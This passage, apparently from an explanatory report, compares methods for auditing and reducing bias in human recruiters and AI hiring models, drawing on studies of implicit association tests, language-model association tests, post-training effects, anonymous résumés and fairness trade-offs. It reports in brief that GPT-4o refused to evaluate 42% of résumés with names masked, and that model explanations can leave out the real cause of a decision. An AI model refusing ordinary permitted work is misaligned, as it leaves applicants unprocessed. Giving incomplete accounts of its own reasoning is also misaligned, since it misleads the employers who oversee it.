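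D = (average time in step 4 − average time in step 3) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times

If someone averages 900 milliseconds in step 4 and 750 in step 3, with a standard deviation of 300, D is 0.5.

A score of zero should mean no difference in association, but researchers dispute whether it does. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe critics who think the neutral point on the race test is above zero. If they are right, the test overstates by about 30% the share of people who automatically prefer white people to Black people. Anthony Greenwald, who helped to invent the test, and his colleagues defend zero as the neutral point with an analysis of 36 studies.

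### Reliability and the link to behaviour

When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at 0.50 on average. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that a single score is not accurate enough to diagnose one person's attitude. At that correlation, the best guess for someone's next score is halfway between their first score and the average. If recruiters average 0.3 and one of them scores 0.7, her expected next score is 0.5. Averaging several scores improves reliability. In a study of associations with alcohol, the average of eight tests over two years had a reliability of 0.89.

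*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023) separated the racial associations behind people's scores from the processes that help them answer accurately. Among 2,036 people who took the race test twice, the accuracy processes were fairly stable, but the associations were not. Whether the associations change with circumstances or the test measures them poorly, a single high score is weak evidence of a lasting attitude.

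People also tend to get more extreme scores on their first test than on later ones, so scores can fall after bias training even if the training had no effect.

Early evidence suggested that Implicit Association Test scores predict behaviour. A 2009 meta-analysis, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, found that they predicted behaviour between Black and white people better than self-reports did. Greenwald (2015) gives the average correlations as 0.24 for the test and 0.12 for self-reports.

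A much larger meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), found a weaker link. It combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of 0.10 between the standard test and behaviour such as discrimination. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 53% of people with above-average scores would discriminate more than average, compared with 47% of those with below-average scores. An employer that used the test to choose its recruiters would do little better than chance. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found a similar correlation of 0.08 across 250 outcomes.

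The correlations vary widely around the average. Kurdi and colleagues expected most to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average was 0.37 in thirteen studies with the most suitable designs, where, for instance, the test closely matched the behaviour. But the median study had only 40 participants, and the researchers wrote that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken" because they were so small.

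Greenwald argues that small correlations can matter when they affect many people. That is a good reason to study bias across a population, but it does not make the test suitable for judging one recruiter.

Direct questions may work better than their reputation suggests. Kurdi and colleagues found that the Implicit Association Test and self-reports each added a similar amount to the prediction of behaviour. *On the relationship between indirect measures* (2026), a collaboration between researchers with opposing views, found that white Americans' self-reports predicted discrimination better than indirect tests did, and accounted for about 45% of the variation. It also found some evidence that indirect tests did better among people with less self-control or less motivation to control prejudice. Replication Index's blog post *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that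 the test and self-reports may largely measure the same attitude. It also objects that the collaboration included no critic of the test with training in psychological measurement.

Another view is that the test detects associations a person has absorbed from their surroundings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple language models, trained only on ordinary text, reproduced associations like those in human test results. A recruiter could therefore score highly because she knows a stereotype well, whether or not she acts on it.

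### Why people's explanations are weak evidence

Managers' stated reasons are unreliable because people often construct their reasons after choosing, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Kurdi and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, that people explain their judgements with theories built from past experience, which may itself be biased. A sincere explanation can therefore be wrong, as when participants in the experiments with AI advice misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them.

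Another weakness of written reasons is that the writer knows who might read them. But an investigator can check them against other candidates' files. Suppose the payroll recruiter rejects 40 women for "too little experience". If she advanced men with no more experience, her stated reason does not explain her decisions. If she also rejected men with as little experience, the reason is more plausible, though she may still have looked for it after deciding.

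### Association tests for language models

Post-training teaches language models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, so direct questions may reveal little. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 existing bias tests. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype.

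The researchers then adapted the implicit association test. They gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. They scored the answers as follows:

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives a score of 1.

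Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 with 33,600 prompts and found significant bias in 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to show more bias. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a medical version of the test and reported average scores of 0.45 for the newer GPT-4o and 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat.

Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. It showed less bias when it considered one person at a time, which fits the earlier finding that a slight preference has more effect when a model chooses between two candidates.

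A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. One point is half the scale, which runs from −1 to 1, and this partly explains why the link looks much stronger than the one between the human test and behaviour. GPT-4 also completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decision. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with human ones, because the human test measures speed and theirs counts words.

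They also compared the answers with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. They used embeddings from other OpenAI models because they had no access to GPT-4's own. Bias in these embeddings was only moderately related to bias in GPT-4's answers, and the answers predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the embeddings did. An examiner may therefore learn more about how a model will behave by testing it than by examining its internals.

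### Why a model's explanation may omit the cause

A language model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. This process does not ensure that the explanation includes everything that affected the decision. Post-training may also favour explanations that people find acceptable. An applicant's name could therefore change the decision even if the explanation mentions only her skills.

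Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, and it largely failed to detect the stereotypes that their tests had measured. A model's self-assessment can therefore miss a bias, although they did not ask what had caused each decision. By contrast, when *Could you be wrong* (2025) tested a prompt that encourages the model to reconsider, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. This admission is hard to interpret unless researchers also check whether the model admits to bias after giving unbiased answers.

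Asking for reasons can also change the decision, as it did in Gerszberg and colleagues' study. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning before answering can reduce bias on association tests. However, a less biased answer does not prove that the written reasoning is complete.

Swapping names repeatedly is a better check. If the decision keeps changing with the name but the explanations never mention the name, they leave out a cause of the decision.

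### Ten models before and after post-training

Developers of some language models publish both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the post-trained version. Researchers can therefore compare the same model before and after post-training, whereas they have no copy of a human recruiter from before her training. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the two versions of ten models from ten developers, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.

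The researchers created 760 contests, ten for each of 76 graduate occupations. Each contest had a vacancy and two short candidate profiles, based on data from real adverts and careers. The researchers made eight versions of one profile by varying whether the name was Black or white, whether it was male or female, and whether the graduation year implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The rival's profile stayed the same. Each model chose between the two candidates 20 times for each version, with the order reversed half the time.

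The base models called back the older versions about 2 percentage points less often than the younger ones, and the post-trained models about 6 points less often. The gap widened by 3.6 points, which the paper writes as 3.6%. It grew in eight of the ten models, most in Granite 4, where it went from 0 to 10 points.

Callbacks for Black candidates rose by 1.5 points, but two models account for nearly all of the increase. This only weakly supports the idea that post-training caused the racial gap to reverse between older and newer models.

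After post-training, the models' callbacks also depended more on qualifications. How closely a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. This match measures similarity of wording, so the increase does not show that the models picked people who would do the job better.

The age result is harder to interpret because some base models barely did the task. Granite 4's base version took almost no account of skills, so it may show no age gap only because it ignored most of the profile. Among the four base models that responded most strongly to skills, the age gap grew in two after post-training and shrank in the other two. Part of the average change may therefore come from models learning to use the profile at all. Graduation year can also suggest slow career progress as well as age, for example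 when a candidate who graduated in 1996 has the same job title as one who graduated in 2016.

### Separating shared bias from shared judgement of merit

If several models reject the same people, the models may share a bias or may rate qualifications similarly. Bone and colleagues separated these explanations using the eight versions of each profile.

To measure shared bias, they took the callback rate for the young white man's version and calculated how far each other version differed from it. They then checked whether these differences followed the same pattern in different models. To measure other agreement, they averaged the callback rates for all eight versions, which cancels out the effect of the candidate's name and age, and checked whether the models favoured the same profiles. A hypothetical example with two models shows the difference:

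| Profile | Model X, younger | Model X, older | Model Y, younger | Model Y, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Model X's averages are 85% and 25%, and model Y's are 80% and 20%, so they treat merit similarly. But only X marks candidates down for age.

After post-training, the average correlation between models rose by 0.38 for general agreement and by 0.09 for bias. Bone and colleagues reasonably conclude that better judgement of qualifications explains most of the new agreement. However, the two measures are not fully separate, because the rival's name and age stayed the same throughout each contest. If every model marked down an older rival, that shared bias would be counted as agreement about merit.

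The researchers also measured what they call systemic exclusion, which is close to systemic rejection but allows one exception among the models. They counted a candidate as excluded when at least nine of the ten models put the candidate's chance of a callback below 50%. The rate rose from 5.6% for base models to 17.3% for post-trained models. It would have been about 1% if each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others.

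The 17.3% figure does not measure the share of jobseekers who would be shut out of work. Each contest has one winner and one loser, so ten perfect judges of merit would all reject the same half of the candidates. All the models also judged the same contest, whereas real applicants face different rivals for different jobs. The figure also depends heavily on the task. When the models rated candidates from 1 to 10, exclusion rates rose from under 1% before post-training to around 50% after it.

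More worryingly, post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The profiles were otherwise the same, so this difference must come from the graduation year. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards.

### Tracing the age gap to one stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) publishes versions of its Olmo model from several stages of post-training, which allowed Bone and colleagues to see when the age gap grew:

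| Version of Olmo | Difference in callbacks for older candidates |
|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | −10.1 points |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | −9.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | −9.3 points |

Almost all of the increase happened during supervised fine-tuning, which also improved the matching of qualifications to vacancies the most. The stage that trained Olmo on people's comparisons between answers slightly reduced the age gap, although Bai and colleagues had suggested that such training might amplify bias when models choose between candidates.

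Bone and colleagues acknowledge that this result is for one model. It identifies the training stage responsible but not the examples. Still, it gives the developer a specific set of training data to investigate.

### What access an examiner needs

Kleinberg and colleagues write that examining how a decision-maker was built and experimenting with its behaviour are both impossible with humans. The second part goes too far, since matched-application experiments do test human behaviour, and an employer can add test applications to a recruiter's usual work. But an examiner cannot reset the recruiter after each application or retrieve everything that shaped her judgement. With a model, both can be possible, depending on access:

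| What the examiner has | What the examiner can find out |
|---|---|
| Past decisions | Whether outcomes differ between groups |
| Permission to submit test cases | Whether a name or an age changes the decision |
| The model's weights | How one fixed version behaves and represents groups internally |
| The training data and target | Whether either of them caused the gap |
| Versions from each training stage | When the bias appeared |

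Bai and colleagues could prompt GPT-4 but could not examine its training, so they could only hypothesise about where its bias came from. Bone and colleagues had models from before and after post-training, and in Olmo they could trace a change to a particular training stage. Researchers had likewise found the cause of the health-care algorithm's bias because they had access to its inputs and target. These cases support the prediction that people with access to the data and the model can find causes that they could not find from decisions alone.

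Such access is unusual for commercial products. Bone and colleagues had to limit their study to models with public weights and a public base version, and the researchers who studied pymetrics needed the company's consent. An employer that buys a screening tool may see only its scores, with no right to test it systematically and no information about its training. That employer may understand its recruiter better than its software, because it can question her, watch her work and give her test cases.

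People's biases can be examined to some extent, and algorithms can be examined only if someone provides access. Before buying a tool, an employer should at least get the right to submit test applications to the version configured for its own vacancies, including after updates.

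## Trials of remedies for human bias

An employer that finds bias among its recruiters can train them, change the procedure they follow or hold them accountable for the results. Mullainathan argued that biased people are harder to fix than biased algorithms, but he considered only attempts to change people's minds. Trials of the other remedies test his claim more fairly.

### Training that targets automatic associations

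Much bias training assumes that automatic associations drive discrimination and that weakening them will change behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) examined this idea in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, which covers 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tested procedures for changing scores on the implicit association test and similar tasks, mostly concerning social groups. The researchers used network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures that no single study has compared. If one study tests procedure A against B and another tests A against C, the difference between their results gives an estimate for B against C.

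Exercises that directly weakened an association lowered bias-test scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people who did such an exercise would score as less biased than the average untreated person, compared with 50% if the exercise did nothing. The effect on behaviour was only 0.10 standard deviations, equivalent to 54% behaving with less bias than the average untreated person. Forscher and colleagues also found no sign that exercises changed behaviour by changing test scores, though they warn that measurement problems could have hidden such a link.

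These figures probably overstate the effects in a workplace. The researchers found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. In 82% of the samples, all the participants were university students, and participants were followed over time in under 7%. Forscher and colleagues cite a separate series of experiments in which nine exercises reduced bias on the test immediately but had little or no effect days later.

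### An hour of training for employees

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a global organisation that invited 10,983 employees to take an online course. The researchers randomly assigned the 3,016 who started it to an hour on stereotypes or a similar course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The stereotypes course explained research on bias, gave employees their own result on an implicit association test and let them practise responses to workplace situations.

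In surveys at the end, employees who had taken the course on stereotypes expressed more support for women, by 0.15 standard deviations. They were also readier to admit that they were as biased as other people. But anyone who has just finished a course on bias knows which answers its designers hope for. The organisation therefore also sent three requests that seemed to have nothing to do with the course:

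| Weeks after enrolment closed | Request | Effect of the training across all employees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Name up to five colleagues to mentor over coffee | No significant change in the number of women named |
| 6 | Nominate a colleague for excellent work | No significant change in the number of women nominated |
| 14 | Offer to speak to a new employee, described as male or female at random | No significant change in willingness to speak to a woman rather than a man |

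The clearest change was among women in the United States, who named about one extra woman for every five who took the course. Most of the increase came from women using the scheme to meet senior colleagues, which may help their careers but does not make a biased manager fairer. American employees also nominated slightly more colleagues from racial minorities for excellent work, but only minority employees changed their behaviour. All the participants had volunteered, so the trial cannot show how reluctant managers would respond to compulsory training.

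### Seven minutes before a hiring decision

*Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (Arslan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that replaced the general course with a seven-minute video about the manager's next hiring decision. The researchers randomly divided managers at a telecommunications and engineering firm of about 100,000 employees into three groups. The first group received a link to the video just before choosing whom to interview. In it, two senior executives asked them to judge skills, consider which perspectives their team lacked and try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. The second group received a similar video about building effective teams, which did not mention diversity. The third group received nothing.

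The main analysis covered 10,433 vacancies. It included managers who never watched the video because, if keener managers were more likely to watch, leaving out the others would have made the training look more effective than it was. The table compares the diversity video with no video. "Non-national" means a citizen of a country other than the one where the job was.

| Outcome for a vacancy | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
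|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | +3.0 | +12% |
| Woman hired | Not statistically significant | – |
| At least one non-national shortlisted | +2.7 | +13% |
| Non-national hired | +2.1 | +20% |
| At least one female non-national shortlisted | +2.1 | +28% |
| Female non-national hired | +1.2 | +41% |

The evidence on shortlists is stronger than the evidence on hiring. The researchers planned the analysis of women in advance and found no significant rise in women hired. They added the analysis of non-nationals later, when they could not get data on race, and it left out the 39% of vacancies where the firm did not know the new hire's nationality.

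Hiring can also become more diverse without becoming less biased. The executives had asked for people from underrepresented groups, and Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that managers may simply have complied. The trial did not measure whether the extra candidates were better than those they displaced, so it cannot show whether the managers had previously treated anyone unfairly.

A concrete task probably helps because general advice leaves managers to work out what to do differently. Timing probably matters too, because the effects of training can fade before a manager next hires anyone, but it may matter less than the researchers expected. Some managers in the trial filled several vacancies and received the email only for the first, yet the effect did not fade significantly over their later vacancies. The researchers suggest that managers may have learned from meeting a wider range of candidates,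 or may have remembered that senior executives cared about the results.

The video differed from ordinary training in its timing, speakers, task and open appeal for diversity, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these features. A firm could isolate the effect of timing by sending the same video to some managers just before they draw up a shortlist and to others several months earlier.

### Structured interviews

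A change of procedure can make bias harder to act on without changing anyone's mind. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer against a written scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer can ask a favoured candidate easier questions, or decide afterwards that the candidate's best answer matters most. Fixed questions and scoring make both harder to do.

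In a 1998 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Huffcutt and Roth found that Black and Hispanic candidates scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than white candidates in job interviews. The gap was smaller in highly structured interviews. This supports structuring interviews, but different employers ran them for different jobs, so structure may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

Even with fixed questions, interviewers may not judge each answer on its merits. In the study by Avery and colleagues, evaluators had fixed questions and criteria, yet their first score for each applicant strongly predicted their later scores. An employer could weaken this effect by having interviewers score every candidate's first answer before they hear anyone's second, which is easy with recordings.

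A procedure can also fail because staff can reach the same judgement using other information. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser studied appraisals at a multinational company where managers usually saw employees' self-ratings. Women of colour rated themselves lowest, but the overall gaps by gender and race stayed the same when an outside event made the self-ratings unavailable, because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. There was some evidence that the change helped women of colour who were new to the company and had no earlier ratings.

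### When hiding names works

Hiding names removes information that a biased assessor could use. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), a column by the economist Haruka Uchida, reports an experiment at a computational neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly chose which of 245 reviewers would see authors' names, then randomly assigned each of 657 papers to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not.

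Reviewers who saw applicants' names gave lower scores to students than to senior researchers, and lower scores to applicants from outside the top 20 universities. Hiding the names nearly eliminated the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. It also narrowed the gap in scores between universities, but it made no significant difference by gender.

Hiding names could have made the reviewers less accurate, since an author's record may indicate the quality of a paper. Uchida therefore tracked whether each paper was published and how often it was cited over five years. Scores from reviewers who had not seen the names predicted these outcomes as well as scores from reviewers who had.

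In a second experiment, reviewers reported what they expected of the papers and their authors. They were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks, and together these beliefs explained the whole gap between students and senior researchers. The beliefs did not explain the gap between universities, which looks more like taste-based discrimination. Hiding names reduced both gaps, so an employer may not need to know which kind of discrimination is occurring before using this remedy. But career stage and university are not protected characteristics, and the result may not apply to race.

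### Why anonymous résumés harmed minority candidates in France

A large French trial had the opposite result. A 2006 law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. The state employment agency tested the idea with volunteers instead, in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the scheme. For each vacancy, the agency randomly decided whether to remove the top of the résumé, which showed details such as name, age, gender and address. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* reports a sample of 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates.

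J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports on a study of minority candidates, defined as immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods. Firms interviewed them at a rate 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates when résumés were ordinary, and 13 points below when résumés were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

One reason is that 62% of the firms invited agreed to take part, and these firms were already more likely to interview minority candidates. Anonymity stopped them from favouring those candidates. Another is that minority candidates more often had breaks in their work history, which firms seem to have excused when they knew a candidate's background.

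A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a recruiter interviews 20% of candidates with an unbroken work history and 5% of those with a break, and that 40% of minority candidates and 10% of majority candidates have a break. If the recruiter sees everyone's background and overlooks breaks for minority candidates, she interviews 20% of them and 18.5% of the majority. If she cannot see backgrounds, she applies the same rule to everyone and interviews 14% of minority candidates and 18.5% of the majority, an impact ratio of 0.76.

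The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. But the trial covered only firms that volunteered. Compulsory anonymity would also apply to firms that discriminate, where it could help.

### What other trials of anonymity found

Rinne (2025), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, reviews evidence from seven countries and concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination but must be used carefully. An earlier edition of the review from IZA World of Labor explains that anonymity helps minority candidates where employers previously discriminated against them, harms them where employers favoured them, and changes little where employers treated everyone alike. Results from eight German organisations in a trial fitted all three patterns.

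In most trials, minority and comparable majority candidates had similar chances of an interview once their applications were anonymous. Evidence on job offers is scarcer, and employers who learn a candidate's identity at the interview may discriminate then instead. In Gothenburg, Sweden, anonymous applications to the local administration led to more job offers for women but not for migrants. Two Dutch trials found no difference in job offers between minority and majority candidates, with or without anonymity.

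A standard application form that omits personal details works well, but blacking out details on completed applications is slow and prone to error. Even a carefully designed form can contain clues to these details, such as a period of maternity leave.

Anonymity can also change how applicants behave and hide information that employers could use to interpret an application. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* reports an online experiment with 4,674 participants in which women set themselves lower performance targets than equally able men, and candidates with higher targets were more likely to get the job. An employer who does not know a candidate's gender cannot allow for this difference. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) summarises another online experiment, presented by Anne Boring, in which anonymity encouraged more people to apply for work that did not fit the stereotype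 of their group. But rejection after an anonymous application discouraged people, especially women, from applying again more than ordinary rejection did.

The review *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) recommends that employers take identity into account instead of relying on formal evaluations that ignore it. The French result supports this advice for employers that already want to help minority candidates, but at employers that discriminate, following it would give staff back the information they misuse.

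### Blind auditions and the dispute over them

The most famous evidence for hiding candidates' identity comes from American orchestras, most of which began putting a screen between musicians and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (1997) compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen, so that differences in ability would not distort the result. They found that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and made her several times as likely to win the final. They also estimated that screens explained 30% to 55% of the rise in women's share of new hires. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the research, also titled *Orchestrating Impartiality*, gives only the 30% figure.

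The evidence on who was hired is much weaker than one would expect from these numbers. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* quotes Goldin and Rouse's finding that women were about 5 percentage points more likely than men to be hired in completely blind auditions without a semifinal. The effect was nil with a semifinal and about 1 percentage point across all rounds. None of these effects was statistically significant.

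*Can blind auditions help women succeed* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reports that the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he could not work out how the researchers had calculated the 50%. Goldin replied that the figure came from looking only at cases involving the same people. The newspaper rightly adds that noisy data does not prove that screens had no effect or that juries did not discriminate. But the conference experiment gives employers better evidence that hiding identity works, because it assigned blind review at random, while the orchestras chose when to adopt screens.

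### Showing people their own record

Feedback might reduce bias if people do not realise that they are biased, or if they know that others are watching. The best-known example comes from professional basketball in the United States, where newspapers reported in May 2007 on a finding that referees called more fouls on players of a different race from their own. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), Pope, Price and Wolfers found that this bias continued until the news coverage and then disappeared.

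This result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of referees who missed the news. Feedback is also unusually powerful in basketball, because the public watches every decision and anyone can count the fouls. A recruiter's rejections are private, and she may handle too few similar applicants for her record to show a reliable pattern.

### Making managers answer for their decisions

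People who expect to justify a decision may think about it more carefully. Williams (2023) tested this idea in an experiment and found that decision-makers decided differently depending on the racial make-up of the committee they answered to.

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* studied 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at a company. Holding the managers accountable did not measurably narrow the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. The researchers think that neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explains this. Similar accountability wording did change decisions in an online experiment, so a result from a hypothetical exercise may not hold among a company's own managers.

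Accountability can also mean giving someone responsibility for the organisation's results, rather than asking each manager to justify a rating. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Workplaces made more progress after they appointed a diversity manager or set up a task force.

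This evidence is correlational, as Chang and colleagues note. A company that appoints a diversity manager may already be more determined to change. Dobbin and Kalev later recommended voluntary training, and research they co-wrote suggests that managers resist measures they see as controlling. Both Chang and colleagues and Arslan and colleagues made their training voluntary.

### How well Mullainathan's claim holds up

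The trials largely support Mullainathan's view that it is hard to change people's minds. Exercises that shift automatic associations have almost no effect on behaviour, and an hour of training did not change how most employees treated women. The short video had more effect, but it may have changed what managers thought the firm wanted rather than what they believed about applicants.

His claim is much weaker when the remedy for human bias is a change in procedure. The conference almost eliminated a gap in its final decisions as soon as it hid names, with no loss of accuracy. The correction to the health-care algorithm removed most of the bias in its scores, but the correction's effect on patients' places is unknown. On this evidence, a good procedure can reduce bias in human decisions as much as a software update can reduce it in a model.

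However, a procedure such as hiding applicants' names works only while the employer keeps using it, because reviewers may be just as biased once they can see the names again. It also covers only the stages where the employer can limit what staff see or decide. If a firm hides the names on applications, interviewers will still see the applicants' faces, and even if they ask a fixed set of questions, someone still has to judge the answers.

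The French trial also shows that an employer can make matters worse by limiting discretion without knowing which group its staff favour. The payroll firm could find out by hiding names and other clues to gender on a random half of its applications. If its recruiter's bias caused the whole 18-point gap between men and women, hiding those clues should close it. The firm would need about 1,000 applications, half of them from women, for an 80% chance of detecting that change.

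## Tests of remedies for AI bias

A developer who finds bias in a model can change the outcome it predicts, the data it learns from, the information it receives, how it is trained or how an employer uses its scores. Each fix corrects only some causes of bias, so a fix that works on one model may do nothing for another.

### A better target and better data

The target, meaning the outcome an algorithm is built to predict, is the first thing to check, because later repairs rarely make up for a wrong one. Changing the target also produced the best-documented improvement, removing 84% of the measured bias in the health-care algorithm. A good target can be hard to find, though. As Rambachan and colleagues point out, health is reflected in many kinds of record and has no obvious single measure, so the developers used cost because it was convenient. Employers have the same problem when they decide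 what counts as good performance.

If the target is sound but the data is unbalanced, developers can collect more records from the group they know least about. A cheaper option is reweighting, which makes some existing records count for more in training. One common rule sets the weights so that both groups appear to have the same hiring rate:

weight = number of such records if hiring rates were equal ÷ actual number

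In the earlier example, managers hired 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B, although 500 in each group could do the job. The overall hiring rate is 32.5%, or 325 per group, so each hired B applicant gets a weight of 325 ÷ 250 = 1.3, and each hired A applicant gets 325 ÷ 400 = 0.81. Rejected applicants get weights of 0.9 in group B and 1.125 in group A.

A model trained on the weighted records scores able applicants from group A at 0.74 and those from group B at 0.59, compared with 0.80 and 0.50 before weighting. The gap has halved, but a firm that selects everyone above 0.6 still takes nobody from group B. The weights balance each group as a whole, whereas the managers' bias affected only the able applicants.

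### Removing protected characteristics

Deleting race or sex from a model's inputs, the most obvious remedy, often fails because other inputs act as proxies. Reuters reported in 2018 that a recruiting tool that Amazon later abandoned had marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool neutral to those terms but could not guarantee that nothing else in a résumé would have the same effect. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The engineers had removed individual clues to sex, but the tool was still predicting whom Amazon would have hired, so any remaining clue could improve its predictions.

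Language models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 such résumés for real jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, using languages to infer ethnicity and activities and hobbies to infer gender.

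These details also affected the results. When 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, the best-treated group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. Some of the details may have been relevant to the job, since a robotics club can suggest technical ability. But Chinese versions still won most often in a smaller test of four models, where only the language varied. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gap may be smaller with ordinary résumés.

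Removing names still helps when the name is the main clue to gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-format résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Replacing the name with a privacy marker removed almost the whole difference in the four models the researchers could analyse. This was guaranteed, because the two versions then had identical text. The result shows that the name caused the gap in this experiment, but not that removing names would work on real résumés, which contain other clues.

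The repair also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés with the privacy marker. An employer using this repair would have needed another way to process those applicants.

### Why a repair needs a chosen measure of fairness

Developers have to decide which gap between groups matters before they can reduce it. Suppose 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B could do a job well. A tool recommends 80% of the capable applicants in each group and wrongly recommends 20% of the others, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

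| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, recommended | 480 | 240 |
| Other applicants | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, recommended | 80 | 140 |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 480 ÷ 560 = 86% | 240 ÷ 380 = 63% |

An employer would soon notice that recommended B applicants do worse in the job, and might start to discount the tool's recommendations of B applicants. The tool also recommends 56% of A applicants and 38% of B applicants, an impact ratio of 0.68.

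Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these quantities. In hiring terms, it is:

share of others wrongly recommended = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × c

Here p is the share of a group that is capable, r is the share of recommendations that are right, and c is the share of capable applicants whom the tool recommends. If 86% of recommendations are to be right in group B as well, and the tool is still to recommend 80% of capable applicants, it can recommend only 5.7% of the group B applicants who are not capable. An applicant who is not capable would then be 3.5 times as likely to be recommended in group A as in group B.

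To equalise selection rates, the tool would have to recommend 56% of group B, or 560 people. Only 300 people in the group are capable, so at most 54% of those recommendations could be right.

This conflict led to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. According to her formula, if ratings are equally accurate and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each group, it must flag Black defendants who do not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white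 ones. The actual difference was larger because COMPAS also identified a larger share of Black reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They considered three conditions:

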